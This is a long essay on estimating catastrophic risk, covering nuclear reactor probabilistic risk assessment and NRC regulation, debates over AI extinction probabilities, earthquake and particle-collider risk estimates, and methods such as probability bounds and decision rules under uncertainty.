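NRC staff had already used the total in some regulatory work. Stephen Lewis, a lawyer for the NRC staff (not the physicist), sent a licensing appeal board a memo with the results of a staff survey (Lewis 1979). The survey found that staff had mentioned the study often but had relied on it heavily in only a few cases, three of which needed another look. In one of them, engineers had used the overall core-melt probability as a benchmark when deciding how reliable emergency shutdown systems should be. According to the memo, most NRC letters on the subject also did not explain how uncertain the results were.

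In a television discussion that week, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, John Taylor of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse welcomed using PRA for relative assessments, to set priorities and learn from small incidents. But he also wanted to use it to compare nuclear power with other energy sources, which requires a total risk figure, and he was confident that nuclear would come out safer.

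### Three Mile Island

Thomas Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled that the policy statement "had a chilling effect on the staff". Then, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had listed small leaks and operator error among the main contributors to the risk of a meltdown. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, an article by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s historian, commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and research priorities.

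Three Mile Island is good evidence for the study's rankings, especially as its reactor came from a different manufacturer than those at the two plants studied. One accident is much weaker evidence about whether the 1 in 20,000 estimate was right. Even for the rankings it is only one success, and a study that lists thousands of accident paths will usually include something like the accident that happens. But this study had put small leaks and human error near the top when designers were worrying about enormous pipe breaks, and that counts in its favour. The warning had been available since 1974, but most of the argument in those years was about the comparison with meteors.

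### Safety goals and expert opinion

A ranking can't show when a plant is safe enough, and after Three Mile Island the NRC needed a way to decide that. In 1986 it adopted safety goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

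The Reactor Safety Study gives a yearly risk of 1 in 1,600 for death from all accidents, so the first goal would allow a reactor to add about 1 in 1.6 million. The study's own figure of 1 in 5 billion is more than 3,000 times lower. But the NRC had told Congress seven years earlier that it did not trust that kind of figure. It intended the goals for judging its rules in general, not as a test each plant had to pass to get a licence, and later added a working benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage frequency.

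The NRC also replaced the old estimates with NUREG-1150, published in its final form in 1990, which covered five plants and treated uncertainty much more thoroughly. Where data could not settle a question, such as whether the containment building would hold under a given pressure, the team convened panels of experts. The experts studied the evidence, practised stating probabilities, and then each gave a distribution with reasons. The team averaged the distributions with equal weights and ran the whole model many times, drawing a different set of values on each run, to produce a spread of results for each plant.

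Averaging experts' estimates can produce a number that none of them believes. If one expert thinks a containment has a 1% chance of failing and another says 50%, the average is 25.5%. Sampling from both opinions at least keeps the disagreement in the spread of the final results. For earthquakes, two research groups had produced rival estimates, and the team published separate results for each, so anyone who wanted a single total would have to choose between them.

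In the 1990s the NRC began to call its approach "risk-informed". The word was meant to distinguish it from regulation based on risk numbers alone, since engineers still have to keep safety margins and several independent layers of protection whatever the PRA shows. Guidance from 1998 on changes to existing plants is a good example. If a company wants to alter its plant, its analysts calculate how much the core damage frequency would rise:

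- A rise of less than 1 in a million per year is normally acceptable, and the company need not calculate the total unless there are signs that it is high.
- Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the NRC will consider the change if the total is below 1 in 10,000.
- The NRC would not normally accept a larger rise.

The guidance mostly follows the 1979 policy, because it relies on the difference between two runs of the same model, and many of the model's errors should cancel. But in the middle band, the company still needs the total. A plant with an overlooked accident path that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year would pass this check, because the path is missing from the total as well.

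### Who checks the numbers in 2026

The NRC is now giving PRA a larger role. In March 2026 it approved *Part 53*, an optional set of licensing rules that makes PRA central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and to planning for emergencies and security. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), PRA is largely complementary under the older rules, and applicants under the new ones propose their own risk measures and targets. The new rules also cover reactors with novel fuels and coolants, which have little or no operating record. In 1979 the NRC had allowed absolute probabilities for subsystems only where the data were adequate.

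A court ruling in July 2026 depended on a total: the consequences of a severe reactor accident multiplied by their probability. American reactors get a first licence for up to 40 years and can renew it for up to 20 more at a time. Of the 94 reactors operating at the end of 2024, 85 had renewed at least once. The NRC assesses the environmental effects of a severe accident once, for all plants, and in 2024 it again called them "small" because this total was low. The environmental groups Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club argued that the NRC had not properly considered ageing parts or climate change.

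Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025) reports that at the October 2025 hearing, Judge Patricia Millett asked how an assessment could be reasonable if it looked at past risk instead of "the risk to come". She nevertheless joined a unanimous ruling for the NRC. Garcia's opinion in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) relies heavily on a safety margin. The NRC's new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the cautious upper limits it had used in 1996, which it had already called small. The risk would have to rise more than a hundredfold to matter, and the groups did not dispute this.

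The NRC described the difference as a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent", and the court quoted the phrase without comment. Nothing can decrease by more than 100%, and a figure that is 120 times lower has fallen by about 99%. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but it suggests that courts don't check numbers like these closely. The law required the judges to ask only whether the NRC had explained itself and stayed within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

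In 1979 the NRC told its staff to use the parts of an analysis and distrust the total. Here a low total helped to justify not studying one of the parts, ageing, in more detail. The NRC assumed that components fail at a constant rate as they age, because its inspection and maintenance rules are designed to keep the rate constant. If an accident needs three ageing parts to fail independently, and each has become five times as likely to fail, the accident is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as likely, which uses up the margin. The groups offered no evidence of such an increase, and it would take a serious breakdown in maintenance. But such a breakdown would affect many parts at once, so it is the kind of common cause that earlier analysts had missed.

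Patel (2026) reported in *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* that the ruling lets the NRC keep using one generic analysis. Applicants must disclose significant new information, and NRC staff still review how each plant will manage ageing, but a renewal does not otherwise reopen the accident estimate.

Two weeks before the ruling, the NRC had proposed new rules for its environmental reviews as part of a "wholesale revision" of its regulations that President Trump ordered in May 2025. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC would stop publishing draft reviews for public comment and would let applicants write their own, under its supervision. The reviews would still cover radiation risks, but outsiders would lose a chance to find mistakes before a review became final, and companies could write the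 first version of estimates that they benefit from. The Reactor Safety Study's draft drew about 90 letters of comment in 1974. Lewis's group was later able to criticise the answers to those letters because critics had been allowed to comment on the draft.

The NRC is also narrowing the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose consultant E. P. Epler had contradicted General Electric's figure for shutdown failures. Under a rule published on 17 November 2026, the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The NRC would no longer have to send it licence renewals, and the committee would no longer regularly review the agency's safety research or have the power to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) says that the rule takes effect on 1 February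 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

The NRC can still ask the committee to review anything, and the committee's chairman supports the change. A new kind of reactor should also count as novel. But the committee is less likely to see an estimate that everyone has accepted for years, as regulators once accepted the figure of one in a million.

That means the NRC's own staff and people who challenge a licence must do more of the checking. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that the agency has lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". The NRC says it will keep doing independent reviews. A later article in the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) series describes new hearing rules for cases announced from 3 December 2026. The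 rules set strict deadlines and no longer require NRC staff to provide a file of relevant documents. The NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers, but an outside expert who wants to challenge a PRA in detail will have less time and less material.

### When the ranking is wrong too

A ranking stays correct if an error affects every accident path equally, but many errors affect some paths more than others. In the earlier example of a plant with two backup generators, the owner could either buy a third generator or improve the power line so that outages are half as frequent. If the generators fail independently, the third one cuts the risk of losing all power by 99%, and the better line cuts it by 50%. If a tenth of generator failures have a shared cause, the third generator cuts the risk by only 7%, while the better line still cuts it by half. An analyst who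 misses the shared cause would get the total wrong and also recommend the less effective improvement.

Random errors can do more harm to a ranking than to a total. Suppose two accident paths each have a true frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, and analysts estimate one three times too high and the other three times too low. The errors partly cancel in the sum, which is about 1.7 times too high. In the ranking, one path looks nine times as likely as the other, though they are equally likely. The AEC's reviewers noticed this problem in 1974. They thought poor failure data might not affect the study's estimate of overall risk very much but could matter more for the intermediate probabilities.

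Caution can also distort a ranking. Engineers tend to assume the worst about parts they don't understand, which may put those parts near the top. A hazard that has been rare so far may instead rank too low. Down To Earth's *US court backs Nuclear Regulatory Commission on aging reactors* (2026) explains that, in the licence-renewal case, the NRC said storms and floods contribute much less to the risk than earthquakes and fires do. The NRC gave this low ranking, which was based on current data, as one of its reasons for not modelling how climate change might make storms worse, even though that modelling might have changed the ranking.

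Supporters of the position have a good reply to the generator example, which is that an analyst can calculate the ranking several times with different shares of common-cause failure. If the better repair changes, the owner learns that the share matters and can look for shared fuel tanks or valves without knowing the exact figure. Staff can also correct the parts of an analysis over time, because pumps and generators fail often enough for staff to count the failures. Harold Lewis wanted an outside agency to investigate minor reactor incidents, much as American investigators do for aircraft accidents, partly to catch what "pure theoretical methodology won't tell us about".

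The two mistakes also have different consequences. An owner who trusts a bad ranking may spend money on the wrong repair, but one who trusts a total that is far too low may see no need for repairs at all. This argument is strong for engineers who will run the plant anyway and want to know what to work on next.

A ranking is less helpful to someone deciding whether the plant should run, because every ranking has something at the top, whether the plant is safe or dangerous. In the television discussion of January 1979, Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the uncertainties were so large that nobody could exclude the possibility that reactors were "genuinely unsafe". He also argued that the engineering science of the time could not put a reliable number on the danger.

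## The case that no defensible number exists

Kendall doubted that anyone could reliably quantify the danger from reactors, although engineers had years of records on pumps, valves and power cuts. Nobody has comparable records for the risk that advanced AI will wipe out humanity, yet people often put numbers on it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10%, according to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

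Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such figures. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they considered the latest estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence. They think a forecaster can answer by pointing to past cases, to a theory or to her own judgement.

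An insurer estimates your chance of a car crash from the crashes of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. The insurer could use drivers in your city or drivers of your age, and the estimates might differ by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

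The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. If AI belongs with earlier technologies, none of which has killed everyone, the frequency so far is zero. One reader of the essay proposed meetings between peoples of very unequal power, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, which gives a much higher estimate. More data on either class would not show which one is right.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, and then assuming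 a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions are right, they don't help predict whether people would keep control of such an AI.

That leaves judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the more worried AI experts and the less worried professional forecasters differed by a factor of at least 100. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz likewise says that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". But disagreement shows only that most of the forecasters must be wrong. Some of them may have good reasons for their numbers, though an outsider may not be able to tell which ones.

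Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, the usual way to judge forecasters, can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

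Those totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. The forecasters disagree only about events with a true probability below 1%, which make up about 1,000 of the 100,000, so a tester who asked only about such events would need only about 1,000 questions. A tester could therefore catch someone who exaggerates rare dangers, given a thousand rare events that resemble the one of interest. Nobody can find those for extinction by AI, so the argument about track records also depends on the missing reference class.

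### Reasons a government can give

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government, unlike someone betting on a horse, must explain its decisions, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly for anyone to use. Such a ban would burden particular companies and users, and they argue that a government could not justify it to them by reporting that an expert feels the risk is 10%.

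Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the method and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing. They have no objection to companies or academics using forecasts of AI risk. In the 2026 preface, they add that quantified forecasts are good in general and that Narayanan advises a forecasting panel on AI. They are happy for people to predict when AI will pass particular tests or how it will affect jobs, because such forecasts can be checked often enough to show who is good at them. They concede that easily scored forecasts may be the least useful. For example, one popular forecasting question defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance in graduate exams. They agreed with the forecasters' 96% for 2040, but thought the definition too weak to matter much for policy.

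Their standard for governments could also apply to the companies that build AI. Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. A member of the public could reasonably reject a developer's hunch that the risk is small, just as a developer could reject a forecaster's more pessimistic one. A government that does not restrict the developer also owes the public a reason.

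### Uncertainty in both directions

Many readers of the essay made a similar objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, but Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and say such restrictions would probably increase the danger. They want policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and one reader asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

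Their answer, in a footnote, is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle for how a government should act when it doesn't know the risk, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. Someone who puts more weight on the danger to bystanders could adopt the opposite principle just as consistently.

Another reader asked what would happen if a large share of national-security specialists put the chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons next year at around 5%. The specialists would have no validated model and hardly any past cases, but a government would be foolish to ignore them. This is the familiar argument that somebody has to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that it already applied to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials.

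Forecasters reply that numbers are still clearer than words like "negligible", and cite Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave an invasion before 2023 a 34% chance. They raised this to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still running articles that said it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. These numbers were useful even though the event had no obvious reference class, but the forecasters had plenty of news to learn from and got the answer within weeks.

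One example used to defend numerical estimates supports them more strongly than its author seems to have intended. Someone puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million, gives a huge AI-assisted cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise her estimate to 1 in 1,000 if the attack happened. These beliefs are contradictory, because a 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 implies a current risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times her stated figure. If she had said only that the risk was tiny, the attack unlikely and its implications worrying, nobody could have noticed the mistake.

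Even a numerical probability can be ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists. It is also often unclear what a p(doom) assumes about how people will respond. As one reader pointed out, the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth has a natural baseline, which is the chance if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because the companies that make it more powerful also work on making it controllable, partly so that it will sell. Two people who agree about the technology could state very different probabilities because one expects governments to step in.

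### A 70% chance of an earthquake

Statisticians argued about probabilities of catastrophe before anyone talked about p(doom). In 1999 the US Geological Survey (USGS) announced a 70% probability, give or take 10 points, of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the San Francisco Bay region before 2030. The USGS's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds* credits the figure to a working group of more than 100 geologists, seismologists, geophysicists and mathematicians.

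In 2003 the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark asked what it meant to give a 70% chance of a large earthquake between 2000 and 2030. Minimally Sufficient's *What is the chance of an earthquake* (2018), a summary by a member of a statistics reading group, goes through the possible answers. The figure can't come from symmetry, like the odds for a die, because earthquakes don't have equally likely outcomes. It is hard to read as a frequency, because that period will happen only once. It could be a degree of belief, but then it is unclear why anyone else should care. Freedman and Stark preferred to treat it as a property of the working group's model, a mixture of observations, physics and educated guesses. The model may or may not match the real world, and large earthquakes in the region are too rare to check whether it does.

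The later history of the figure fits this reading. By 2003 the USGS had cut it to 62% for the period to 2032, according to the Associated Press' *Study SF Bay area likely to face destructive earthquake by 2032* (2003). The faults had hardly changed in four years, so most of the drop must have come from changes in the analysis. The most recent figure is about 74% for the next 30 years, according to ABC7 News' *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*. If no large earthquake occurs by 2030, that would not refute the original estimate either, because the stated chance of that outcome was 30%.

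The earthquake probability is still useful to people in San Francisco. Anyone who would secure their bookshelves at 74% would also do it at 62%. The USGS gave a figure of 72% in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) and advised communities to take simple steps to reduce injuries and damage. That advice doesn't depend on the exact probability or on what probability means.

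Freedman and Stark's objection applies more widely than Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to AI forecasts. Earthquake forecasters have past earthquakes to count and a theory of how stress builds up along a fault, so they do much better on the first two of Narayanan and Kapoor's tests than anyone forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and say they object only because the AI forecasts are bad. If Freedman and Stark are right, the published figures for reactors and dikes are also properties of models.

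Stark still held this view two decades later. In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022), he calls many widely used models "an elaborate means of making up numbers" and complains that once a number exists, people take it seriously and rarely examine the model behind it.

Sometimes there isn't even a model. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their analysis gave strong physical reasons why it would not, but no probability. In 1959 a magazine reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have called off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, where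 the figure came from. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought the figure far too large.

### When the analysis may be wrong

Even a properly calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

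P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The upright bar means "given". Risk reports supply only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe given that the analysis is sound. Suppose that a report puts this at one in a billion. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.000001001,

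or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

An analysis can fail because of a mistaken theory, a model that leaves out something important, or an error in the calculations. Ord and colleagues give an example of each. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using physics that did not yet include radioactivity. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

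Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that they are right raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

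### The collider reports

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had produced the 1957 reactor study, had to assess the risk from a new particle collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collider, which was about to start, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more strangelets until it had consumed the Earth.

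Two groups of physicists examined this possibility. Both had theoretical reasons to think it couldn't happen, but they also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. One group used the Moon's survival to derive upper limits on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years of operation. In the final version of its paper, these ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. The other group used the rate at which stars explode to derive a main limit of 1 in 50 million.

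Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero. But a limit can reassure people by itself only if they would be willing to go ahead with a risk that large. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance means 60,000. Kent argues that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

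The physicists also misread their own numbers. The second group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but its limit on the risk works out at 2 in a billion a year, which would mean a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period. The first group originally described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It removed the phrase after Kent objected, and said that its theoretical arguments were sufficient. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new approval based on the revised paper, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

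Kent's standard comes from British rules on radioactive waste, which set a target of less than one in a million a year for the chance of an event that might kill about five people. For an event that would kill everyone, the same standard would require a risk below about one in a quadrillion a year. Kent accepts that a collider's benefits could justify some risk, but he wants people to agree on an acceptable limit before the experiment, with the help of experts who have no stake in it.

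Ord and colleagues doubt that an argument like the second group's can support such a small number. That argument had about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the yearly risk it was meant to rule out. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this kind of argument. Only people on a planet that has survived can ask whether planets survive, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their repaired argument still supported the original conclusion, giving an even lower limit of less than 1 in a trillion a year.

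When CERN built the Large Hadron Collider, people worried that it would make black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote a safety analysis that contains no probability of disaster. They argued that any such black holes would evaporate at once. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth has already survived the charged ones that cosmic rays would have made. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter or others like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers the case where the previous one fails.

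*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the chance of a flaw in the analysis were one in a trillion, and the risk given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the resulting risk would still be ten quadrillion times his figure. The number adds nothing to the written arguments, which a reader can check.

### Small numbers and large ones

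Ord and colleagues don't show that no number exists. They replace a very small number with a larger one that depends on two new guesses:

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total, when the analysis gives 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |

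The first guess, the chance that the analysis is flawed, has some evidence behind it. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the leading journals do. Particle physics papers may be more reliable, but retractions also miss many errors. There is no such evidence for the risk if the analysis is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is. For the Large Hadron Collider, they calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume that without a substantial argument. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to the closely related habit of giving a far-fetched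 claim a probability of 1% or so without new evidence, then relying on the enormous stakes to make the case. By that standard, anyone who puts the risk at 0.15% or more also needs an argument.

The correction is smaller for the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt figure of 1 in 20,000 a year. If the study had a 1 in 100 chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case was 1 in 1,000 a year, the overall risk would be about 1 in 17,000 a year.

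A high estimate changes little if the analysis behind it is very probably sound. If the estimate is 10% and the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk lies between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the risk is if the analysis is flawed. For AI, though, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would be far too optimistic. Someone who thinks the reasoning behind a 10% estimate has only a 50% chance of being sound could end up anywhere between 5% and 55%. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even 5% is high enough to justify a great deal of spending on safety. To conclude that the risk is negligible, they would have to give the reasoning almost no weight and also have other grounds for thinking the risk is tiny.

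## The case for publishing bounds or scenarios instead

When the evidence supports only a range, such as 5% to 55%, some analysts would publish that range. They share some of the doubts about invented numbers, but they blame the demand for a single probability and think an analyst can be quantitative without one.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an outcome with two figures. "Belief" measures the evidence that it will happen. "Plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't:

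plausibility of an outcome = 1 − belief in its opposite.

In his die example, you have seen six faces' worth of notation only in part: one star, two blanks, and three faces you haven't seen. One face in six definitely has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6. Two faces are definitely blank, so belief in a blank is 2/6 and the plausibility of a star is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is 3/6, the share of the die you haven't seen.

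Suppose you then turn over the other three faces and find one more star and two more blanks. Belief and plausibility both become 2/6. Someone who had estimated the probability at 1/3 from the visible faces would still publish 1/3, even though they had seen only half the die before and have now seen all of it.

Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The expert's ignorance is 100% minus the sum of these two answers. If an expert answers 5% for and 20% against, her ignorance is 75%. The plausibility of a catastrophe is then 80%, which is the 5% plus the 75%.

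The answers might also show what people disagree about. In one study that Lohn cites, a group of sceptics put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and a worried group put it at 25%. He converts evidence into a probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence, for and against, and leaving ignorance out. On that rule, the two groups could have exactly the same belief in a catastrophe:

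| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

Lohn made these figures up to show what is possible. The groups' reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. The worried group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. But nobody had asked either group to estimate how much it didn't know.

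The table depends heavily on Lohn's conversion rule. Someone with no idea which way the missing evidence would point might split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. From the same evidence, the sceptics' probability would then be about 25% and the worried group's about 50%, which would shrink a 250-fold disagreement to a factor of two.

Combining experts is harder still. Lohn imagines two who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The result depends on what the other 85% and 80% mean, and on what the analyst does when the experts conflict:

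| What the analyst assumes | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is evidence against, and conflict is discarded (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is evidence against, and conflict counts as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is evidence against, and both experts read the same evidence (logarithmic pooling) | about 17% | about 17% |

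Under Dempster's rule, for example, the experts agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The rule discards the remaining 0.29, where they conflict, which leaves 0.03 out of 0.71, or 4.2%. This is well below the 15% and 20% the experts gave. That makes sense if each has separate and strong evidence against a catastrophe, but it would be badly wrong if they had read the same articles.

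Lohn admits that this variety of answers is an important shortcoming, and that when experts conflict, belief and plausibility may not bound the probability. He also concedes that experts will find the new quantities as hard to judge as the old one. His main aim is to communicate risk more clearly, and his two questions would do that even if nobody combined the answers. An analyst who combines them should publish each expert's answers alongside the result.

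### Choosing with a range of probabilities

The chance of a star on Lohn's die must be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. An imprecise probability is a set like this one, containing every probability consistent with the evidence. Sets also help explain Keynes's claim that some probabilities can't be ranked. If one accident has a chance of between 1% and 20% and another of between 5% and 10%, neither is definitely more likely.

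The usual rule for decisions based on a single probability is to pick the option with the lowest expected loss. A set of probabilities gives each option a range of expected losses, so people need a further rule for comparing the ranges.

Suppose a plant has a 1% to 20% chance of an accident that would cost $100 million. The owner can remove the risk for $12 million or halve it for $4 million.

| Option | Expected cost at 1% | Expected cost at 20% | Greatest regret |
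|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1 million | $20 million | $8 million |
| Halve the risk | $4.5 million | $14 million | $3.5 million |
| Remove the risk | $12 million | $12 million | $11 million |

One common rule is to choose the option whose worst expected outcome is least bad. Removing the risk would cost at most $12 million, compared with at most $14 million and $20 million for the alternatives, so under this rule the owner should remove it.

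Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, where regret is how much more an option costs than the best choice would have cost at the same probability. If the chance is really 1%, an owner who removes the risk spends $12 million when doing nothing would have cost $1 million, a regret of $11 million. Halving the risk never leads to a regret above $3.5 million, so an owner who follows this rule should halve it. Both rules are reasonable, so two owners who read the same published range can reasonably make different choices.

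Bounds can be too wide to be useful. A publisher who always gives a range of 0% to 100% will never be wrong, but the range won't help anyone. An owner who applied the worst-case rule to it would pay almost $100 million to remove the risk, however little evidence there was for it. Readers can also choose the end of a range they like, so the operator would quote the 1% and its opponents the 20%.

Where a range's ends fall matters more than its width. Doing nothing is cheapest if the chance of an accident is below 8%, halving the risk is cheapest between 8% and 16%, and removing it is cheapest above 16%. Removing the risk is therefore the best choice throughout a range of 17% to 60%, while the much narrower range of 7% to 9% leaves the choice open because it crosses the 8% threshold. Unlike a single figure of 10%, a range that leaves the choice open at least shows the owner that her decision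 depends on something she hasn't found out.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed, starts from the plan instead of the probability. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of assumptions about the future, search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails, and publish those conditions.

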